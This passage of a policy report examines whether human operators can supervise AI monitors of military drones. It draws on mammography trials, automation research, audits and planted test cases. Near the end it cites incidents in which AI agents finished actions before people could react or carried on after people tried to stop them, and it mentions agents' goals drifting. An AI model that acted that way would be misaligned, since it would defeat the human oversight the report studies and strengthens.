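Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings, but the margin of uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial rules out a large increase in missed cancers without establishing a decrease. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening, so most of the extra ones probably wouldn't have come to light in that time. Sánchez (2026)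 points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, that nobody knows whether AI-supported reading changes the number of deaths or unnecessary treatments.

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every examination, which is the most important detail for military use. The software removed only the second reading, for about 92% of women, so this design could save at most about half of the readings. An officer who reviews targets alone has no second reader for the software to replace. When an AI monitor closes an alert by itself, the number of people who look at it falls from one to none, which MASAI didn't test.

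The trial's first results hint at what would happen if software closed low-scoring examinations alone. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported on the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, 30,464 examinations scored 7 or less, and radiologists found only six of the group's 244 detected cancers among them. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 100 hours of work for each cancer. Software that closed these examinations alone would have spared the radiologists three-quarters of their first readings and missed about one in 40 of the cancers they found. A hospital short of radiologists might consider that trade, but a ship's captain might not if it meant missing one in 40 incoming missiles.

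The radiologists also used their own judgment. They had instructions to call back every woman the software placed in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that they called back only 38.9% of these women. If they had called back all of them, false alarms would have risen sharply.

Lång and colleagues didn't measure how much time the radiologists saved, but they estimated that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 fewer months for the first 80,000 women, assuming that every reading takes the same time. If looking at the scores and marks made each reading 20% longer, the saving would fall from 44% to 33%. Readings would have to take 79% longer to cancel out the saving, which seems unlikely.

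Results from ordinary screening programmes were similar. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Denmark's programme used AI to cut the reading workload by 33.5%, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false alarms fell. A German study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI, without calling back more women. Neither result comes from a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Still, both results make it less likely that MASAI's success was specific to one Swedish clinic.

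### Why war is a harder test

Swedish radiologists who call a woman back after screening find out whether she has cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may explain why the gain in detection grew from 20% in the first report to 29% in the full trial, as radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it more. A cancer registry also records tumours that screening missed, which made it possible to calculate that screening caught 80.5% of cancers. A military unit has no comparable way to find most of the vehicles or people its software missed, so it could use a much worse monitor for months without knowing.

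An enemy, unlike a tumour, can also adapt to the software. One who learned that low-scoring radar tracks get less scrutiny would try to make an attack look like one of them. The monitor's past record would then be least informative about attacks, which matter most.

Conditions also change faster in war than they did in MASAI, which used one make of scanner, one version of one program and one reading centre. Even in hospitals, software can perform poorly outside the place where its developers tested it. Sánchez describes a deployed model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did badly when outside researchers checked it. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, it gave the first a higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nobody was trying to deceive that model, but a drone's target-recognition software may have to cope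 with new camouflage, as well as smoke and a damaged camera, in the same week.

Much of the work that military staffs want to hand over is also more like working out what is wrong with a patient than reading a mammogram. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI help with that kind of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors who could use GPT-4, an early large language model, scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Newer models are far more capable, but they wouldn't necessarily help doctors more, since the doctors in this trial gained little from access to a model that already outscored them. An intelligence analyst might similarly fail to use a good answer that was available.

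Finally, the radiologists in MASAI were unusually well prepared. Of the 16, 14 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read mammograms alone. The Army's standard course for Maven operators takes eight hours. Many of those operators are experienced in targeting, but the Swedish results may still owe a lot to the expertise of the radiologists who made the final decisions.

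### When the automation fails

MASAI measured what happens when AI is available and working normally. Laboratory experiments can also switch the automation off. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the computer did more of one stage of the work (gathering, analysing, deciding or acting) or took over later stages.

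They ranked the versions in each experiment by level of automation and by how well people did with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means that results rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that they fell with every step up.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
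| Performance on other tasks at the same time | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation usually helped people while it worked, but they tended to know less about what was going on and to do worse when they had to take over. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

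The reduction in workload is the weakest result in the table. In six of the 12 experiments, people rated their workload lower with more automation; in four there was no difference, and in two workload rose. The researchers give a p-value of 0.056 for the average reduction, but their test statistic of −1.28 across 12 experiments corresponds to about 0.11. If automation made no difference to workload, an average reduction at least this large would occur about one time in nine. The correlations measure how consistently workload fell, not by how much, so a designer can't use them to predict how many minutes an operator will save.

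Later reviews don't settle whether handing over monitoring reduces workload. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and concluded that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload in industrial jobs and moderately improves performance and safety. Research on partly automated cars is more mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found about the same workload in drivers using partial automation as in those driving manually. Drivers using partial automation no longer steer, but they have to monitor the car as well as the road.

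Automation can reduce people's awareness without lightening their load, as Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found in an experiment published in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. After the failure, people who had used full automation were slower to decide. They could still report what was on the display but were worse at saying what it meant, and they hadn't rated their workload as any lower. Partial automation did less damage. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness to people passively following the computer's answer instead of actively working through the problem. Researchers call people in this position "out of the loop", but the Pentagon uses the term differently. An officer who approves every strike is formally in the loop, but can still lose awareness of the situation.

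### From information to action

In six of the 18 experiments, the researchers could compare automation that only provided information with automation that also recommended or chose actions. Moving from the first kind to the second made the trade-off much steeper. The correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90.

Operators are probably better prepared for a software failure if the software has only been reporting problems, not recommending what to do about them. Suppose it reports that a drone has strayed from its search area. To decide whether to call the drone back, the operator has to find out how much fuel it has and which other drone could cover the gap. If the software recommends calling it back, the operator can agree without learning either fact. When the software later fails, an operator who looked up those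 facts already has most of what they need, while one who just agreed has to work it out under pressure. Experiments on memory also show that people remember answers they produced themselves better than answers they read.

But the evidence for the size of this jump is thin. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of the three also worked on the 2014 analysis. Most participants in the full set of 18 experiments were students, so it is unclear how well the results apply to experienced workers.

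A separate experiment on simulated weapon release offers some support. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves, after the computer had found and identified the target, than when the computer did everything. Keeping the last step may have kept them more alert. It wouldn't necessarily help them notice that the computer had identified the wrong target, since they could release the weapon without identifying the target themselves.

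An AI monitor is safer when it flags a drone's odd behaviour and leaves the response to the operator than when it closes alerts itself. If it closes alerts, the operator has no reason to build up the knowledge they would need if the monitor stopped working. MASAI's software was also mostly limited to providing information, because it determined how many people would read a mammogram but left the decision about the patient to them.

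### The nuclear control room

The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from research on nuclear power plants. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that simple experiments are a poor guide to complex industrial systems, which in their view differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can fully predict. They tested this idea in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which had licensed expert operators do realistic tasks in a full-scale control room simulator. A computer guided the crews through test procedures with varying degrees of automation. More automation didn't make the crews worse at handling a fault, and their measured situation awareness improved.

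In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation) that the experiment hadn't tested what happens when automation fails. The simulated fault was in a plant valve, and the computer guiding the operators kept working, so it was unsurprising that more automation didn't make them worse at handling the fault. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values, that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that the experiment didn't measure routine performance. The operators did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

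The objection about the valve is convincing, but the nuclear experiment is still useful as evidence about one kind of failure. At the river crossing, either a drone or the monitor can fail while the other keeps working. The nuclear result suggests that experienced operators may handle a drone failure well even with a lot of automation. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the monitor, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to professionals doing real work. It is reasonable to treat the question as open for military monitors too, because the operators are trained but the automation is new.

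### Less practice and harder cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted many of these problems in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must also watch the automation, which is tiring, and take over when it fails. But because the automation does the everyday work, the operator gets little practice at it. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated systems need more training than before, since they step in rarely and in difficult conditions.

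Colonoscopy provides a recent example of possible skill loss. AI can help doctors by pointing out growths during the examination. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Another study found that in examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely.

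The study compared two periods without a control group, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been healthier, or the doctors more rushed. If lost skill does explain all of it, the drop is alarming, because these were practising doctors doing a familiar task. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign that needs better studies, and also describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. If that result holds for operators, a short course on the weaknesses of AI won't replace regular practice.

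MASAI's design may have protected its radiologists from losing skill. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read mammograms with AI, so they did about half of their sessions unaided throughout the trial. Radiologists at a hospital that uses the software for every patient would not get that practice, and Lång and colleagues warn that doctors could come to rely on AI too much once trials have shown it to be safe. That reliance could make later results worse.

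New operators who start out with an AI monitor may have a poor sense of what normal behaviour looks like. A veteran who supervises eight drones through a monitor learned this by making thousands of routine checks, but a recruit who sees only what the monitor flags will see mostly unusual cases. The first generation of operators could therefore do well with a monitor, while the second could struggle with the same software. Few trials run long enough to detect this.

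### Where the saved time goes

Counting the checks that software takes over exaggerates how much time it saves, because the easy checks are the quick ones. The operator at the river crossing makes 32 checks an hour, averaging a minute each. Suppose that 28 are easy and take 34 seconds each, and four are hard and take four minutes each. A monitor that handles all the easy ones takes over 28 of the 32 checks but saves the operator only about half the checking time.

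| Work in each hour | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 28 easy checks | 16 minutes | 0 |
| 4 hard checks | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Reading a one-minute summary every 15 minutes | 0 | 4 minutes |
| Rechecking 4 cases that the monitor closed | 0 | 2 minutes |
| **Total** | **32 minutes** | **22 minutes** |

The monitor takes over 88% of the checks but saves only 31% of the time. Even that assumes the monitor raises no false alarms. Five false alarms an hour, at two minutes each, would cancel that saving. MASAI's 44% may also overstate the time saved, because the second readings that the software removed were all of low-scoring mammograms, which are probably faster to read than the rest.

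Summaries and explanations take effort as well as time. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Army experiment in which 24 Army aviators did several computer tasks at once, while software took over some of the work when it estimated that they were overloaded. In half of the sessions, the display showed what the automation was doing and why. This information increased the aviators' workload, although the researchers had expected a reduction. The aviators also monitored the system less well and had a poorer grasp of what was happening and what would come next.

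This finding suggests that better explanations may not make AI easy to supervise, though a laboratory task with 24 people can't settle the question. An explanation takes time to read whether the automation is right or wrong, but it is most useful when the automation is wrong. An operator with very little spare attention might be better off without explanations most of the time.

Aviators who could choose when the automation took over kept a much better understanding of the situation than those whose automation took over by itself. The submarine monitoring design is closer to the second arrangement, because it automatically controls how much the technician sees. After a busy half hour, a technician might not know which alerts the software had withheld.

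Some of the work moves to other people. Lång and colleagues say that clinics using AI need a system for monitoring the software's performance, partly because developers keep updating it. Agents need even more monitoring. Richard and colleagues argue that tests before deployment can't fully establish that an agent is safe, so units will have to watch for changes in its behaviour, periodically remeasure its normal performance, and look for signs that its goals have drifted. They conclude that the decision to field such a system never really ends. Specialists could do most of this work away from the operator's screen, which would help the operator. But the armed forces would still need to find and pay those specialists, and a report of only the hours saved on watch would omit that cost.

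The time saved is usually filled with other work. In medicine, that is part of the purpose. AJMC, a medical news outlet, quotes Gommers as saying that AI could let radiologists focus on other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times. Armed forces have a similar incentive to give each operator more machines. Air Force officials have already cited lower workload when arguing that pilots can handle more drones.

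At the river crossing, the monitor cuts the operator's work from 32 minutes an hour to 22, or 2.75 minutes for each drone. A commander could therefore assign the operator three more drones, for a total of 11, and the work would take just over 30 minutes an hour, slightly less than without the monitor. But hard cases would take up 73% of the time spent on checks, up from half, and the operator would have few easy cases between them.

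The larger risk comes if the monitor fails. With eight drones, the operator could go back to doing every check by hand, which would take 53% of each hour. With 11, the same checks would take 44 minutes, or 73% of the hour, not counting time spent on alerts and radio calls. That is above the roughly 70% at which performance dropped in earlier studies. An operator who hadn't done the easy checks for months would probably also need longer than 34 seconds for each.

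## Which safeguards keep the operator able to step in?

An operator who has supervised 11 drones through an AI monitor for months may suddenly have to check all of them by hand. Some safeguards keep operators in practice, and others help them notice sooner that the monitor is wrong. Most take some of the operator's time. At the river crossing the monitor saved ten minutes an hour, so safeguards that take longer than that would leave the operator busier than without the monitor.

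### Reviewing what the AI closed

In a random audit, a person reviews a random sample of the events the AI closed by itself. Conklin and colleagues, for example, propose forced reviews of this kind for submarines.

Suppose a monitor closes 9,800 events during an eight-hour watch, and five of those closures are wrong. If the operator reviews a share $f$ of the closed events, the chance that the sample contains at least one of $m$ wrong closures is approximately

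$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^m$$

If five closures in a watch are wrong, a 1% sample has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including at least one of them. The operator spends more than three hours reviewing 98 events at two minutes each, and on 19 watches out of 20 finds nothing wrong. Even when all 98 closures are correct, the unit can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all closures are wrong, which would still allow nearly 300 mistakes per watch.

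A unit that pools its results from three watches a day has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong closure within 20 days. Lawyers use a similar method, the elusion test, when software sorts documents for a court case. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* explains that they review a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones are in the whole pile. A random audit can therefore show over several weeks that a monitor is performing badly, but it will rarely catch a mistake in time to correct it.

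The operator can find more mistakes with the same effort by reviewing the closures most likely to be wrong. Laboratories that screen cervical smears for signs of cancer tried this in the 1990s. American rules required them to recheck 10% of the smears that staff had read as negative, including some random ones and some from patients at higher risk. Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested a machine, made by Patten's employer, that scored how likely each smear was to be abnormal. Among 14,914 cases, the 10% with the highest scores included 35% of the abnormal smears that staff had missed, and 52% of the more serious ones. A random 10% would include about 10% of each group.

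The table applies the 35% figure to the monitor. This assumes that mistakes are as common in the riskiest 1% of closures as in the riskiest 10%, and that the reviewer recognises every mistake.

| Closed events reviewed | Number | Time at two minutes each | Chance of finding a wrong closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 98 | 3.3 hours | 5% |
| Riskiest 1% | 98 | 3.3 hours | 16% |
| Random 10% | 980 | 33 hours | 41% |
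| Riskiest 10% | 980 | 33 hours | 88% |

Risk-weighting triples the chance of finding a mistake in a 1% sample, but the 10% samples would need four extra people per watch.

The military gain could be smaller, because Patten's machine looked for mistakes that people had made. A monitor that scores its own closures will tend to give its worst mistakes low risk scores, so different software should do the scoring, preferably with different data. Some of the sample should stay random, in case an enemy learns which events the software scores as low-risk. Splitting the 98 reviews equally between random and risky events gives about an 11% chance of finding a mistake.

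Results from routine use are harder to interpret. Marshall et al. (1999), in *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears*, found 2.3 to 5.6 times as many errors after their laboratory began using machine scores, with the largest increase for the most serious abnormalities. But staff also rechecked about 25% of negative smears (7,965 of 31,240), while the random part of the old system had covered 10%. Checking more smears could explain much of the smaller increases.

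Audits also need a place in the work schedule. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2016), proposed that rechecked slides count towards the reviewer's daily workload limit. A military unit could similarly count audits as part of the watch. It could also give them to someone off watch, which would protect the operator's time, but the operator would lose the practice.

### Planting test cases

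Airports have a faster way to find out what their screeners miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), describes software that adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to images of real passengers' bags. The screener finds out straight away whether they spotted the added weapon. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

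Planted items add only a small load. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study in which screeners inspected 436,512 images, about 2% of which contained a planted item. Staff screened those bags again for security, which added about one inspection for every 45 images.

Similar tests have worked in military tasks. In four experiments reported in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) planted signals on sonar displays and gave people feedback on their performance. People spent more time looking at the display and detected targets much faster, and the benefit in speed generally grew during the watch. They raised modestly more false alarms but quickly recognised most of them. A fifth experiment with trained sonar operators confirmed the benefits. Seeing more signals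 didn't explain all of the improvement, so the feedback probably mattered. Diaz and Hancock note in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* that researchers still don't know why feedback helps people stay vigilant.

Planted cases work less well if people can recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and after adjusting for how the images were picked, the screeners found something unrealistic in 34%. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. The problem affected 65% of images where the software had put the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images with a bag. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted weapons, but they may do worse with real ones if they have learned to spot the fakes.

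A military unit could plant false faults in a drone's data, to test whether the monitor passes them up, or in the operator's queue, to test only the operator. If the unit planted ten faults in the drones' data each watch, it would have 300 results after 30 watches, enough to estimate a miss rate of 5% to within about 2.5 percentage points. Random audits of the earlier monitor would take about 390 watches to find a single miss. At two minutes each, handling the ten planted cases would take 20 minutes, or 4% of the watch. However, this test measures only how well the monitor detects faults that the testers thought of.

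Planting false targets in a live operation is also much more dangerous than planting a picture of a gun in a suitcase, because someone might fire at one or copy it into an intelligence report. The system would have to reveal each planted target before anyone could act on it, and keep it out of every shared database. Until a unit can guarantee both, it should plant targets only in exercises and limit live tests to harmless faults, such as a false maintenance warning.

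### Practising with automation that fails

Letting people experience an automation failure is more effective than telling them that automation can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned everyone that the aid might fail. During an hour of training, one group also saw it miss two of ten faults, while the other saw it catch all ten.

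The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and silently missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the second had from training, but on a military watch that first failure could be serious.

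The training didn't help with a different kind of error. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment by Manzey's group, wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't make them monitor more when the aid raised no alarm. Operators therefore need practice with each kind of failure, which for a drone monitor means at least missed faults, wrong explanations and bad recommendations.

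*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes more pessimistically that training can't prevent automation bias and that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. This is compatible with Bahner's experiment, in which some trained students still missed faults and most accepted the wrong diagnosis. The experiment also had only about ten people in each group. It tested them straight after the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months. But this training takes no time during the watch, and units can repeat it cheaply in a simulator, where operators could also do the routine checks by hand.

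### Showing the AI's reasoning, or hiding its answer

Displays that show an AI system's reasoning and uncertainty should help operators notice when the system is wrong. Richard and colleagues find that such transparency tends to improve situation awareness and help people use automation more accurately, though the results vary between tasks. They also warn that explanations can increase over-reliance, especially if the explanations are hard to follow or only make the advice sound more plausible.

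In 2021 experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI, and a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model gave little protection. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

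Explanations also increased the Army aviators' workload in Vogl's experiment. A confidence figure is quicker to read, but it helps only if it is accurate. About nine in ten alerts that the system labels 90% certain should turn out to be real, and the unit has to keep checking that they do.

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the operator has given their own. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with AI help. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

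Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They didn't take longer, but radiologists have to study the image anyway. An officer who would otherwise glance at a recommendation and approve it would need more time. The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment also answered before they saw any advice, and some still switched to a wrong answer.

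Operators don't have time to judge first on every decision. At two minutes each, the 45 proposals an hour in the earlier example would take 90 minutes. If only five of them involve something irreversible, judging first on just those five would take ten minutes.

When an AI monitor fills the operator's queue, the operator knows that the AI flagged every event there as suspicious. A unit could avoid this by mixing flagged events, audit samples and planted cases in the queue without labels, so that the operator has to judge each event on its merits. Urgent alerts would still need to skip the queue.

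### Limits, rotation and fewer reports

Laboratories limit how many slides each person may check. The American rule, quoted by ASCT (2012), a professional society for laboratory staff, allows at most 100 slides per person in 24 hours and forbids laboratories to treat that number as a target. Each person also has a limit based on their own performance, and a supervisor reassesses that limit at least every six months. The Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed a limit of 80 gynaecological slides over a workday of at least eight hours, or an average of six minutes per slide. Setting a minimum number of hours also protects review time by preventing staff from rushing through the day's slides.

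The limits rose when machines began to help. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed 200 slides a day with one device and 170 with another, or 2.4 and 2.8 minutes per slide over eight hours. This may be reasonable if the machine points to the right parts of a slide, but it leaves a person less time to notice something elsewhere.

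A cap on utilisation would be a better limit than a fixed number of drones per operator, because the work per drone varies so much. It would be best to calculate utilisation as if the monitor had failed. At the river crossing, checking 11 drones by hand would take 73% of the hour and checking ten would take 67%, so a 70% cap would allow ten at most. Alerts, radio calls and reports would lower that number further.

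Protecting review time helps only if reviewers have something useful to check. The officers in Gaza did not; they confirmed only that a target was a man. A rule for target reviews should therefore name the evidence a reviewer must examine, such as a recent image, and allow enough time to examine it.

The evidence for rotation is better, though it doesn't support one fixed interval. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray display before they take a ten-minute break or switch tasks. Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners continue for up to an hour. The share of planted weapons they caught stayed stable when the flow of bags was low or average, but fell over time when it was high. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. However, the screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the results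 for the full hour may come from people who were coping well. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found that screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of planted weapons at first but 87% after half an hour.

An airport screener taking over a shift can start with the next bag, but a drone operator has to pick up a situation already in progress. Rotating every 20 minutes could cause more errors at handover than it prevents, especially if the operator is following someone. Units could rotate operators often for image checks and less often for surveillance, with an overlap between operators.

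Measuring each operator's performance and retraining those who struggle might help more than shortening everyone's shifts. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 planted images inspected by 1,482 screeners. Screeners caught more of them in a quiet remote room than beside the passengers, and fewer as time and workload increased, but these effects were small compared with the differences between screeners.

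Cutting unnecessary reports would be the easiest change. The hourly written report in the river-crossing example takes ten minutes, as much time as the AI monitor saves. If nobody uses the report, a commander can save that time by cancelling it, without adding software that could fail. To find out, the commander could ask each recipient what they last used it to decide. Records of who authorised an action should stay, because investigators may need them years later.

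### Testing the operator and the AI together

Armed forces rarely have public evidence that their operators can supervise a new AI system. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found the largest gap in supervisability, meaning whether people can effectively supervise a system. They left assessing it to later work, partly because it requires experiments with people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

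A test should measure whether operators catch errors, because operators can be active and confident and still miss them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. Testers should plant faults in the drones, the monitor and the data that both use, and count how many the operators catch.

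Measuring how often operators miss faults takes more planted faults than a short demonstration can include. If operators catch all 30 planted faults, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that it is below 5% takes about 60 faults without a miss. Planting all 60 in one watch would mean a fault every eight minutes, which would keep operators alert. Spreading them over 20 watches would be more realistic.

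Testers also need to time the response, from the first visible sign of trouble until the operator's correction takes effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which agents finished consequential actions before anyone could react, or carried on after people had tried to stop them. Average response times can hide dangerously slow ones. If a drone will enter forbidden airspace in 40 seconds, one response in ten might take a minute even when the average is 25 seconds.

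Approval rates are just as easy to misread. Suppose testers plant ten bad proposals among 200, and two officers each reject ten. Their approval rates are the same, but one may have rejected all the bad proposals and the other ten good ones. Asking officers for their reasons also shows whether they found the real fault or were right by luck, as many of the security analysts in Moosmann's study may have been. Testers can ask in an interview after the test, so this doesn't add to the work on a real watch.

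Testers should repeat all of these measurements at the highest tempo the unit expects, including radio calls, reports and other duties. The tests should also have the AI make errors more often as the problems get harder, as in the ship-avoidance experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. In at least one run, the monitor should fail during the busiest period, with operators who have used it long enough to get out of practice.

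The tests could also compare how much human work different AI systems need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who looked only at accuracy could choose the first system and give its operators about a third more to review.

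If a crew passes the test on a quiet watch but fails it at peak load, the commander can assign fewer drones, add an operator or restrict what the drones may do without approval. The commander should then repeat the test, because requiring more approvals gives the operator more work.

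## When is human control still meaningful if AI does the monitoring?

An AI monitor could find signs of children at a school, score them as too weak to report and dismiss them. Even a crew that passes its test at peak load could then approve a strike on the school without knowing about them. Judging whether people were in control in such a case requires a standard, and the best-known one comes from the debate over autonomous weapons.

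### Tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. It later explained that most people would reject a machine that used force with no human control, but that the word "meaningful" was also necessary because someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. In its 2016 version of the standard, Article 36 asks for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, time for a person to judge and intervene, and someone to hold accountable.

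That list doesn't specify how much understanding or time is enough. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control. They proposed one with two conditions, adapting it from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on when people are morally responsible for what they do.

The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a missile launcher without harming the family next door. A drone tracks those reasons if it would hold fire when a child walked up to the launcher. Hitting the launcher when no child is nearby doesn't prove that the drone would hold fire if one were.

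The second condition, *tracing*, is that people can trace the system's actions to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for its effects. An operator whose only instruction is to fire when a light turns green doesn't meet this condition.

A system can meet one condition without the other. A commander may fully understand a landmine and accept the blame for laying it, but the mine fails tracking because it will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier. An AI monitor could meet tracking but fail tracing if it kept flagging the right things for years after the last person who understood it had left the unit.

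Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system in real time, so a monitoring hierarchy could satisfy both. It is harder to decide whose reasons the monitor should track. The crew want fewer interruptions, while the commander wants to know about any sign of a school. A monitor that hides weak signs puts the crew's reasons ahead of the commander's, and the theory alone provides no way to weigh them.

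### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every case. According to the paper, people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually.

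According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness is deliberate. The Pentagon kept the 2012 wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguities.

The "meaningful" and "appropriate" standards often agree in practice. An officer on a ship under missile attack can't judge each incoming missile, and many supporters of meaningful human control would accept that the officer exercises it by choosing when to switch the defences on and which part of the sky they cover. The standards differ more when someone thinks the level of judgment was too low, because "meaningful" implies a minimum that outsiders can argue about, while "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to decide what each weapon needs.

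The wording quoted here is from 2023 and may have changed since or may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* told the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to make sure that its AI systems respect the chain of command, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, which could make the standard harder to drop.

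The directive exempts systems that aren't weapon systems, so it doesn't cover AI monitors that only filter doubts about a target before they reach the operator. A missile that hits the target an operator selected can therefore comply with the directive even if a monitor kept vital evidence from that operator. CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system would close this gap. Just Security adds that it is unclear how the directive would categorize AI agents that give commanders courses of action.

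### The UN talks

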